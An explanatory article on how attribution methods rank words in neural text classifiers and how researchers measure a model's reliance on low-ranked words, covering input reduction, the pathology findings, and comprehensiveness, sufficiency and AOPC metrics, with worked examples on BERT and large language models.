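# Reliance on unimportant words in neural text classifiers, and how to measure it

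## What does it mean for a classifier to depend on unimportant words?

A neural text classifier is a network that sorts text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Nobody can read the reason for a decision off the network's millions of weights, so researchers have built attribution methods, which score each word of the input by its contribution to the prediction. Users mostly see these scores as a heatmap with the high-scoring words shaded. For many classifiers, the shading is an unreliable guide to which words the prediction depends on, as anyone can check by deleting words and running the classifier again. Deleting the top-scoring words may barely change the output, or deleting the bottom-scoring ones may change it a good deal. Some classifiers also remain highly confident on a fragment of text that no person could classify.

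Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples for Alleviating Pathology of Language Model*, ran the review "One of the greatest movies ever" through BERT, a language model from Google that they had fine-tuned on short reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and combines the embeddings into one vector $r(x)$ for the whole sentence $x$. Each class $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$, and the product $w_k^\top r(x)$ is a raw score for that class. The softmax function then converts the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one:

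$$f(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_y^\top r(x))}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top r(x))}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence, as defined in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018). For this review, BERT predicted "positive" with a confidence of 99.28%. When deleting words, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, track the probability of the label the model originally predicted, while Zhan and colleagues track the probability of the correct label. The two are the same whenever the original prediction was correct.

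### From scores to a ranking

The simplest attribution method is leave-one-out, also known as occlusion. Delete one word, run the classifier on what remains, and record how far the confidence has fallen:

$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without the word $x_i$. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) proposed a similar score, based on the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and tested it on film-review sentences. Such scores can be negative. For example, their LSTM (a network that processes text word by word) was better at recognising the review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" as unfavourable without the word "revelatory".

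Leave-one-out needs one run of the classifier per word, which gets expensive on long texts. Gradient attribution replaces all those runs with a single pass forward and back through the network. It measures how steeply the output changes with the word's embedding $e(x_i)$, and Feng and colleagues multiply that slope by the embedding itself:

$$g(x_i\mid x)\approx e(x_i)\cdot\frac{\partial f(y\mid x)}{\partial e(x_i)}$$

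They report that this shortcut selected the same words for deletion as the exhaustive search did. Zhan and colleagues instead use the length of a gradient vector, $\lVert \partial (w_y^\top r(x))/\partial e(x_i)\rVert_2$, which has no sign. A word that is strong evidence against the prediction gets a negative score from the signed formula and ranks last, whereas the unsigned formula may well rank it near the top. Deleting the "least important" word by the signed formula can therefore remove evidence for the opposite label, which should raise confidence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still uses both occlusion and the product of embedding and gradient, applying them to large language models with quantities such as the log-probability of a generated token in place of class confidence.

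A gradient describes how the output changes only very close to the input, so it can give no credit to a word that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1. The paper proposes integrated gradients, which accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, embeddings made of zeros) to the actual input. The resulting scores add up exactly to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline.

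Sorting the scores from any of these methods ranks the words in a text. Important words are those ranked highest, and unimportant words are those ranked lowest. The cut-off is a convention that varies between papers. *Mitigating the Inconsistency Between Word Saliency and Model Confidence* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used 10% in training. In 2023 Zhan and colleagues counted up to 40% of the words at each end of the ranking. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which runs the same sort of test on large language models, uses cut-offs from the top 10% to the top 50%.

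Both labels come from a method's ranking of the words, not from human judgement. Benchmarks such as *ERASER* (2019) include snippets that human annotators marked as supporting the answer, but a method can rank a word last even if the annotators considered it central. A word's rank also depends on the method as well as the classifier. The table shows BERT's confidence in "positive", in per cent, as Zhan and colleagues deleted words chosen by each of three methods from the review about the greatest movies.

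| Words deleted | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.28 | 99.28 | 99.28 |
| Most important one | 92.68 | 98.77 | 92.68 |
| Most important two | 87.21 | 90.53 | 74.71 |
| Least important one | 99.09 | 92.68 | 99.22 |
| Least important two | 97.61 | 74.71 | 96.23 |
| Least important three | 92.73 | 68.08 | 91.03 |

The two words that integrated gradients ranked least important appear to be the two that occlusion ranked most important, since deleting one and then both gave 92.68% and 74.71% under either ranking. Someone who trusted integrated gradients would conclude that BERT relies on unimportant words in this sentence, while someone who trusted occlusion would conclude the opposite about the same six words.

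Two methods can disagree like this without either being faulty. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while a method that averages over every order of adding the inputs divides the credit evenly, and they concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Other disagreements seem to come from biases in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) studies attribution methods that favour certain words and positions, in a controlled setting where the classifier should not have learned to associate them with any class.

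### Why a low-scoring word can still have a large effect

A classifier can depend on a word that scores as unimportant because importance and influence are usually measured under different conditions. If a word's score is the fall in confidence when that word is deleted, deleting a low-scoring word alone cannot cause a large fall, but deleting it may matter more once other words are gone. Scores are computed from the intact sentence, usually one word at a time, whereas researchers mostly measure influence (the change in confidence or predicted label after real deletions) with several words missing.

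In the occlusion column, the effect of deleting several words can be much larger than their scores on the intact sentence suggest. Deleting the top-ranked word caused a drop of 6.60 points. No other word can have scored higher on the intact sentence, so any two words' scores add up to at most 13.2 points, assuming that occlusion scored words by the same kind of deletion. Deleting two words caused a drop of 24.57 points. Deleting the lowest-ranked word caused a drop of only 0.06 points, but deleting three words, each ranked lowest when it was removed, caused a total drop of 8.25 points, more than deleting the top-ranked word alone.

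*Double Trouble* (2021) gives a starker example. The classifier labels the review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" as positive with a confidence of 1.0, even after any single word is deleted. Every leave-one-out score is therefore zero to the printed precision. The prediction presumably still depends on some of these words, and the scores may be zero because one word can substitute for another.

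Importance rankings can also change as words are deleted. Feng and colleagues tested a question-answering model on a question about which company had won a free advertisement. The word "advertisement" went from the highest rank to the lowest after a single low-ranked word was deleted. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that people who use heatmaps as explanations assume that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, which is not true here. Gradient scores are also limited because they describe the effect of a tiny change in a word's embedding, and deleting the word is a large change.

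### Three findings under the name of pathology

Feng and colleagues framed the problem in 2018, when they described "pathological" behaviour in models for question answering and related tasks. In 2022, Zhan and colleagues widened the term to cover any inconsistency between word saliency, their name for the attribution score, and model confidence. The group published the BERT study above in 2023. *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the interest in word influence to word-substitution attacks. "Pathology" came to cover three findings that are easy to confuse.

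In one sense, a classifier depends on unimportant words when removing the top-ranked words hardly affects its confidence. In their 2022 paper, Zhan and colleagues trained an LSTM on AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, and deleted up to 15 of the highest-ranked words from each test item. Even with 15 words deleted, most confidence values were still above 0.8, and the results were similar to those from deleting the lowest-ranked words.

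Another meaning is that bottom-ranked words matter more than their scores suggest. The 2023 paper illustrates this with the sentence "Gosling provides an amazing performance that dwarfs everything else in the film". Without its six lowest-ranked words it reads "provides amazing performance that dwarfs everything", which is ungrammatical but still clearly praise. Yet deleting those words moved BERT's internal vector far from the original, towards a reworded version that flips the prediction. Deleting the three top-ranked words, "amazing", "dwarfs" and "everything", moved it less. The evidence here is weaker than for the inert top words. Zhan and colleagues infer the fragment's lower confidence from positions in a two-dimensional projection, and over the whole test set confidence mostly stayed high after unimportant words were deleted. Some sentences behave like the Gosling one, but they are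 not typical.

A model can remain highly confident in its prediction when the only words left in its input are meaningless on their own. Feng and colleagues shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Such a remnant shows that the surviving words are enough for the prediction on their own. It does not show that low-ranked words have a lot of influence, although the 2022 paper comes close to saying so when it describes pathology as low-saliency words having more impact than expected. Suppose a classifier depends only on the word "movies" and predicts "positive" with 99% confidence whenever the word is present. Leave-one-out ranks "movies" first, because deleting it sharply lowers the confidence and deleting everything else changes nothing. The remnant "movies" keeps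 the 99% confidence, although no person could tell praise from blame in it, and the low-ranked words have no influence at all. Input reduction, the procedure that yields these remnants, deletes the lowest-ranked word for as long as the prediction holds, so it can run furthest where low-ranked words have the least influence. In the cases of Feng and colleagues, the surviving words were often not the ones that attribution had picked out in the full question.

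The reverse combination is also possible. A classifier could lose confidence whenever function words are missing, yet never be confident on nonsense. Each finding therefore needs its own test. The three tests are deleting words from the top of the ranking, deleting words from the bottom, and showing people the words that remain.

The imaginary "movies" classifier has a different fault. It relies on a spurious cue, a feature that happens to go with the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. Zhan and colleagues mention rumour detectors in which prepositions get extremely high saliency, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that models for classifying arguments tend to overfit to the vocabulary of particular topics. When such a cue ranks high, the heatmap is useful because a user can see the prepositions at the top and distrust the model. In the sense used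 here, those prepositions are important words. Dependence on unimportant words is harder to catch because the heatmap highlights other words.

### Faithfulness and broken sentences

Faithfulness is the degree to which attribution scores reflect what drives the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but false. They argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement or correct labels, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. By that standard, the meaningless remnant is not a test of faithfulness, because it depends on how people react to the text. It casts doubt on the model's confidence. Deleting words from the top and bottom of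 the ranking fits the standard better, though not when the test follows the correct label, as Zhan and colleagues' does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists such deletion as one of several ways to measure faithfulness that are not equivalent. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and will mislead on some inputs. A misleading explanation of a single review is therefore weak evidence against a method.

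A classifier learns from whole sentences, so a remnant like "One of the ever" is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in its training data. Feng and colleagues blame the remnants on neural networks' frequent overconfidence on such inputs, which ordinary training does not teach them to correct. A fall in confidence is also hard to interpret, because it could come from the loss of a word or from the oddity of the remaining text. Sundararajan and colleagues met the same problem in 2017. They could think of no empirical test that would separate the side effects of altering the input from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead.

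## What happens when the lowest-ranked words are removed?

Feng and colleagues obtained their meaningless remnants through input reduction, which shortens an input one word at a time:

1. Score every word still in the input.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on what is left.
4. If the prediction is the same as on the full input, go back to step 1. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

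The procedure recomputes the scores after every deletion. It holds the model to its own original prediction and never uses the correct answer.

One example comes from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph of text. The paragraph describes where two American football teams stayed and trained. The Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. Input reduction shortens only the question. The model picks the first and last words of its answer separately, so there are two confidence values at each step.

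| Question | Confidence (first word, last word) | Next word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
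| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

After the first deletion, a reader could no longer tell which team the question was about. The model still answered "Stanford University", and it kept that answer through every further deletion, down to "did practice Super?". Feng and colleagues describe its confidence as high throughout, but it roughly halved on that final version.

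"Broncos" is removed first because it has the lowest gradient score in the full question. Feng and colleagues do not blame the attribution method, because the model does make little use of the team's name. A user can discover this fault by noticing that the heatmap leaves "Broncos" unshaded. But a heatmap of the full question can't reveal odd behavior that starts only after several words are removed.

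Feng and colleagues wanted the shortest possible remnants because these are potentially the most meaningless. Always deleting the lowest-ranked word may not produce the shortest remnant, so they added beam search, which follows several partly shortened versions of the input at once and can delete any of the $k$ lowest-ranked words at each step. They set $k$ to five because larger values gave comparable results, and limited the choice to the $\max(1,\min(k,L-3))$ lowest-ranked words when $L$ words remain. With eight or more words left, any of the lowest five can be deleted, but with five left, only the lowest two can. The three highest-ranked words cannot be deleted until they are the only ones left. The resulting remnants are worst cases, so they are weak evidence about how a model handles a typical damaged sentence.

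### Three tasks, and what people made of the remnants

Besides SQuAD, Feng and colleagues used SNLI and VQA. In SNLI, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the hypothesis in SNLI and only the question in VQA. The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

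Individual examples can differ from that overall pattern. Given the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", the SNLI model classified the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" as a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", the model still predicted a contradiction, but with a confidence of 0.706. A human reader would more likely say that "dancing" follows from the premise.

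A remnant counts against the model only if people cannot answer correctly from it either. Feng and colleagues tested this with crowd workers, on 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group answered the original examples and another answered the reduced ones. In a second experiment, workers saw an original and chose between two remnants of the same length, one from input reduction and one from random deletion. The last column of the table gives the share who preferred the remnant from input reduction. All figures are percentages except the two SQuAD accuracies, which are F1 scores, a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

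| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred to random remnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

Feng and colleagues chose examples the model answered correctly and removed words only while its prediction stayed the same, so the model was right on every example before and after reduction. Human accuracy fell by about 49 percentage points on SQuAD and on entailment, and by 36 on VQA.

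Only SNLI is text classification, and the results there are mixed. Accuracy on neutral pairs barely changed, but this is hard to interpret because the workers already did poorly on the neutral originals, and "neutral" is a natural answer for anyone who cannot tell. Averaging accuracy over the three classes avoids this problem. Someone who guessed without reading would average 33% whichever answer they favoured, because any gain in one class would be offset by losses in the others. The workers averaged 69% on the originals and 47% on the remnants. One or two words of a hypothesis therefore still carried some information, and Feng and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label.

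Preferences between the two kinds of remnant were close to even, and furthest from even on VQA. This is partly to be expected, because two fragments of one or two words often give little reason to prefer either one. The comparison does not show how often the model would have kept its prediction on the random remnants. If it nearly always did, almost any short fragment would preserve the prediction, and the ranking would hardly matter.

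In all three tasks the model also received a second input in full (the paragraph, the premise or the image). A classifier of film reviews has no second input, so the results may not carry over to it. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis and for Quizbowl, a trivia task, but give no figures for either. They also tested whether SNLI remnants carry over from one network to another. They took fifty remnants from each class, all made with one network, and ran them through a second network of a different design, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. The remnants probably contain cues that both networks learned from the same data. SNLI's hypotheses are known to contain such cues, and a model can learn the task from them without the premises.

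### Deleting from both ends of the ranking

Input reduction deletes only the lowest-ranked words, so it cannot show whether the top-ranked words matter more. The 2022 test by Zhan and colleagues deleted words from both ends of the ranking. The LSTM's confidence mostly stayed above 0.8 even without the 15 top-ranked words of an AG News item, and the distribution of confidence values was only slightly flatter than after deletions from the bottom. AG News has four topics, so a model with no useful information should have a confidence of about 0.25.

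Zhan and colleagues did not ask people to classify the shortened items, so it is unclear how much of this is a fault. A report on a football match contains many football words, and a person might recognise the topic without the 15 most telling ones. Such redundancy would explain why deletions from either end made so little difference. It also weakens one of their examples, a review that calls a film "wry and engrossing" despite its rough edges. BERT's confidence that the review was positive hardly fell when the important words "wry" and "rough" were removed. But the shortened review still calls the film engrossing, so a person would have stayed confident too.

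The short Rotten Tomatoes reviews leave less room for redundancy. In 2023, Zhan and colleagues deleted words from these reviews and measured BERT's confidence in the correct label. Confidence stayed high when they deleted the lowest-ranked words. When they deleted the top-ranked words, it stayed close to 1 for many reviews and dropped to nearly 0 where the prediction flipped. With only two classes, a confidence near 0 in the correct label means a confidence near 1 in the wrong one, so BERT seldom became unsure as important words were removed.

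This result is less damning than the LSTM result, since the top-ranked words evidently decide the label of some reviews. Zhan and colleagues nevertheless call the distributions for the two kinds of deletion similar. The averages are close. Over deletions of up to 40% of the words, confidence fell by an average of 0.06 when deletion started from the top-ranked words and 0.03 when it started from the lowest-ranked. But the average can hide a small group of reviews on which confidence fell almost to zero.

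### Large language models as classifiers

The classifiers above each learned a single task from labelled examples. A large language model can classify a text when prompted, and this changes the test. Researchers who use the model through a company's interface may lack access to its gradients or probabilities. Its output may also be a refusal instead of a label.

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews. They could not read off class probabilities, so they asked ChatGPT to write its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Models sometimes refused to classify sentences with missing words, so they added to the prompt that it did not matter whether the sentence made sense. Refusal is sensible when the remaining words are meaningless, but an ordinary softmax classifier cannot refuse, because its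 probabilities always add up to one over the available labels. The added instruction made ChatGPT easier to compare with older classifiers, but it also suppressed a behaviour that might distinguish ChatGPT from them.

In one test, Huang and colleagues deleted roughly the most important fifth of the words in each sentence. The model's written confidence fell by 0.10 to 0.18 on average, depending on the prompt and on how they chose the words. When they kept only those words and deleted the rest, it fell by 0.25 to 0.34. The words ranked less important therefore contributed to the model's confidence, though the comparison is uneven because the second deletion removes about four times as many words. In another test, deleting the most important word changed the label in only 7% to 18% of the sentences. Huang and colleagues doubt that the model's predictions are fine-grained enough to change when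 one word is removed from a long sentence, and they add that people would find the same task ill-posed.

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), researchers ask a model to list the words it needs to determine a review's sentiment. In one example, the model lists "awful" and "worst" from a review of a film about Ned Kelly. The researchers then replace the listed words with a visible marker and ask for the sentiment again in a fresh session, allowing "unknown" as an answer. This is a fairer way to test for overconfidence, because a model that still answers "negative" could have answered "unknown".

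In *FrugalPrompt*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) come closer to the two-sided test. To make prompts cheaper, they ranked tokens (words or pieces of words) with two attribution methods, GlobEnc and DecompX, and kept only the highest-ranked ones. For comparison, they also kept only the lowest-ranked tokens or a random selection. OpenAI's model o3-mini classified about 95.5% of 1,000 IMDb film reviews correctly from the full text. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, on the shortened reviews.

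| Tokens kept | GlobEnc, top | GlobEnc, bottom | DecompX, top | DecompX, bottom | Random (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95.6 | 91.4 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 95.1, 94.2 |
| 60% | 94.1 | 76.0 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 89.3, 90.1 |
| 50% | 93.2 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 88.6, 89.3 |

When GlobEnc ranks the tokens, o3-mini is nearly as accurate with the top half as with the whole review, and not far above the 50% expected from guessing with the bottom half, as one would hope. When DecompX ranks them, o3-mini is less accurate with the top half than with the bottom half, and far less accurate with either than with a random half.

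The DecompX columns do not show that o3-mini depends on words that are unimportant to it. Both rankings come from a BERT model with 110 million parameters, and Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the words that matter to BERT also matter to the larger models. DecompX also gives opposite signs to evidence for and against a class, so removing the lowest-ranked words may remove one side of a mixed review. Its ranking does worse than random deletion, which makes it a poor guide to which words o3-mini depends on.

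When half of each review was randomly deleted, o3-mini lost only about seven points of accuracy. Raiyan and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on the test reviews and their labels. They concede that leftover sentiment words or ordinary robustness to missing text would explain the result equally well, and that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also measured accuracy but not confidence, which can fall sharply without changing any predicted labels.

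### Punctuation and stop words

Other researchers choose low-information words by grammatical type instead of by attribution, and delete punctuation, articles, or stop words (very common words such as "the" and "and"). Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, first measured how much of the preceding text a model stores at each token. They trained a second network to reconstruct all the text before a token using only the internal vectors that the model computes for that token. Reconstruction worked best from determiners (such as "the" and "this") and punctuation marks, and nouns were among the worst tokens to reconstruct from. This held for models of various sizes from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

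They then deleted such words from two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong hides a few relevant facts in a long, distracting text. The table gives Llama-3 8B's accuracy in per cent.

| Deleted | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| Articles | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| Punctuation | 41.9 | 35.9 |
| Stop words | 36.5 | 33.1 |
| Stop words and punctuation | 35.1 | 30.7 |
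| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 40.3 | 36.0 |

Most of the loss comes from removing stop words, some of which carry meaning. Many stop-word lists include "not", and removing it from an exam question changes the answer. To check for this problem, Razzhigaev and colleagues asked GPT-4o, another language model, to delete stop words and punctuation only where the meaning would survive (last row). Llama's accuracy still fell, but by about a third as much as when they deleted all stop words and punctuation.

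Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial tokens play an outsized role in preserving context. Their deletions do not fully establish this, because they did not delete an equal number of nouns or verbs for comparison. A second network can recover earlier text from a comma's vectors, but that does not mean the model uses this information when it answers.

*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting "the" from question-answering prompts has almost no impact, whereas deleting "a" lowers performance. Deleting the same word does more damage in long contexts. One speculative explanation in the paper is that models may use the tokens of uninformative words as registers, which hold intermediate results. This would fit the reconstruction results. If so, an attribution method might well rank such a word high, and the word would then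 count as important even if it means little to a reader. None of these experiments ranks the words by attribution, so they cannot show whether the influential function words also have low attribution scores.

### Shorter and longer prompts

Work on shortening prompts, like input reduction, removes text while keeping the output the same. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies this idea to few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples of a task. On average, 65.3% of the characters could be removed without changing the content of the output. The share ranged from 38.4% to 87.3% across models and settings, and the two largest models tolerated the most removal. Size does not fully explain the differences, since a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters tolerated less than a Llama model with 8 billion. The procedure removes parts of the instructions and examples, so a drastically shortened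 prompt does not mean that the model would accept a meaningless text to classify.

In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern with model size. They had language models rewrite 60 long, open-ended prompts as briefly as possible. Prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shrank more than those for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the outputs stayed about equally close to the original outputs. Rewriting can express the same meaning in fewer words, which deletion cannot do, so the two results do not directly conflict.

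Adding low-information text can also change a model's behavior. Juston and colleagues cite earlier studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of large language models. Large amounts of blank space or masked tokens had the same effect. Even tokens with no content can therefore have some effect on accuracy, although these studies did not measure confidence in a class label.

No one seems to have directly repeated Feng and colleagues' experiment on a large language model. A repeat would shorten a text according to the model's own attribution scores, offer "unknown" as an answer at every step, and then show people the remaining words. The removal tests in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* use fixed cut-offs and stop well before reaching the one-word remnants that made the 2018 results striking.

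## How is the gap between important and unimportant words measured?

The gap is how much more a model's confidence falls after deleting the top-ranked words than after deleting the bottom-ranked words. Researchers measure it in two main ways. They average the fall in confidence over a series of deletions, or they count how many words they can delete before the predicted label changes. The two methods can produce opposite results for the same model.

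### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence after the deletion of the important words. The definition comes from *ERASER*. If $x_{-\text{top }k}$ is the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-\text{top }k})$$

A high value means that the important words did influence the prediction. A negative value means that the model became more confident without them.

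Sufficiency has two definitions. In *ERASER*, it is the fall in confidence when the model sees only the important words, $x_{\text{top }k}$. In their 2023 paper, Zhan and colleagues instead delete the $k$ lowest-ranked words and leave the rest:

$$\text{original sufficiency}=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{\text{top }k})$$

$$\text{sufficiency in Zhan and colleagues}=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-\text{bottom }k})$$

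Both versions of sufficiency remove the lowest-ranked words, and a low value is good in both, but they differ in how much they remove. *ERASER* keeps the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of a text, while Zhan and colleagues delete at most 40%, so about 60% or more remains. In a 20-word review, the 10% setting in *ERASER* leaves two words, and the largest deletion by Zhan and colleagues leaves twelve. A sufficiency of 0.1 would therefore be respectable under *ERASER*'s definition but poor under the later one.

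Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier labels the review "Brilliant and moving, not boring" as positive, and one explanation picks out only "brilliant" while another picks out only "not". Original sufficiency ranks "brilliant" higher, because the classifier would stay confident if given that word alone, whereas "not" alone carries no opinion of the film. Comprehensiveness ranks "not" higher, because deleting it turns "not boring" into "boring", while deleting "brilliant" leaves "moving, not boring", which is still praise. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can reverse a ranking in this way. They conclude that the choice between the measures is not a neutral technical decision and needs to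 be justified by what the explanation is supposed to claim.

### Averaging over many deletions

A single value of $k$ is arbitrary, so researchers usually average over several. The technique comes from image classification. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) ranked the regions of an image by importance and tracked the network's output as they removed one region after another. Plotting the output against the number of removals gives a falling curve. The area between the starting level and this curve is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and it is large when the output falls early and steeply.

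For text, Zhan and colleagues define two such areas, where $K$ is the largest number of words they delete:

$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{comp}}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-\text{top }k})\right]$$

$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{suff}}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-\text{bottom }k})\right]$$

They set $K$ to 40% of the words in each text, and take $y$ to be the correct label. Subtracting the second area from the first gives the AOPC difference. The confidence on the full text cancels out:

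$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[f(y\mid x_{-\text{bottom }k})-f(y\mid x_{-\text{top }k})\right]$$

At each step, the formula compares two texts of the same length, one without its least important words and one without its most important words. The area between the two curves, proposed by Samek and colleagues, is a forerunner of this measure.

A random ranking has an expected AOPC difference of zero, because the two deletions are the same size and so do the same damage on average. Subtracting original sufficiency from comprehensiveness would not generally give zero for a random ranking. On the film reviews in *ERASER*, a random ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and an original sufficiency of 0.330, so the difference is −0.27 even though the ranking contains no information. *ERASER* reports the two values separately, next to those of the random ranking.

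The choice of divisor matters for short texts. The sum has $K$ terms but the formula divides by $K+1$, which amounts to counting the intact text as one more step with a fall of zero. The highest possible AOPC is therefore $K/(K+1)$, reached when a classifier goes from complete certainty to zero confidence at the first deletion. This maximum is 0.67 for a six-word review with $K=2$, and 0.95 for a 50-word review with $K=20$. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) divides by the number of steps instead, which gives higher values for the same data.

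The average also gives more weight to higher-ranked words, because the top-ranked word is missing from all $K$ shortened texts and the word ranked $K$-th is missing from only one. A ranking that gets its first few words right can therefore score well even if the order further down is poor.

Papers differ a little on which values are desirable. In *ERASER*, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low, with no lower limit on sufficiency. In their 2022 paper, Zhan and colleagues want sufficiency to lie between zero and comprehensiveness, since unimportant words still provide some context and the model should lose a little confidence without them. In 2023 they ask for a high AOPC comprehensiveness, a low AOPC sufficiency and a large difference between the two. If a model becomes more confident without unimportant words, its sufficiency is negative, which increases this difference but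 puts the model outside the range considered reasonable in 2022. Some work on word-substitution attacks tries to make the influence of words more alike instead of aiming for a large gap.

### One sentence, three gaps

The review "One of the greatest movies ever" has six words, and 40% of six is 2.4, so $K=2$. BERT's confidence that the review is positive was 99.28%. It fell to 92.68% without the word that gradient attribution ranked first, and to 87.21% without the top two. Those are falls of 6.60 and 12.07 percentage points, so the AOPC comprehensiveness is

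$$\frac{6.60+12.07}{3}=6.22$$

Deleting the lowest-ranked word and then the lowest two left confidences of 99.09% and 97.61%, which are falls of 0.19 and 1.67 points:

$$\frac{0.19+1.67}{3}=0.62$$

The AOPC difference is 6.22 − 0.62 = 5.60 points, or about 0.056 on the scale from 0 to 1. The same steps with integrated gradients and occlusion give the other two columns below. All values are in percentage points.

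| Step | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall without the top word | 6.60 | 0.51 | 6.60 |
| Fall without the top two | 12.07 | 8.75 | 24.57 |
| AOPC comprehensiveness | 6.22 | 3.09 | 10.39 |
| Fall without the lowest word | 0.19 | 6.60 | 0.06 |
| Fall without the lowest two | 1.67 | 24.57 | 3.05 |
| AOPC sufficiency | 0.62 | 10.39 | 1.04 |
| AOPC difference | 5.60 | −7.30 | 9.35 |

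For the same BERT model and the same review, the gap is 0.056 when words are ranked by gradient attribution, −0.073 with integrated gradients and 0.094 with occlusion. Changing only the ranking method can therefore change the sign of the gap.

Occlusion has an advantage here because it scores each word by how much confidence falls when that word alone is removed, which is also what the first step of the AOPC measures. Removing its top-ranked word therefore lowers confidence the most, and removing its bottom-ranked word lowers it the least, so the first step of the gap can't be negative for any model. Occlusion's lead over gradient attribution comes almost entirely from the second step. With $K=1$ and a divisor of 2, the gap would be 0.033 for occlusion and 0.032 for gradient attribution.

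One short sentence cannot show how often methods disagree this much, but *ERASER* has results for whole test sets. One of its tasks, FEVER, is to decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim. The classifier is BERT with an LSTM on top, and the AOPC comprehensiveness depends heavily on how one ranks the words:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Original sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 |
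| Gradient | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 |

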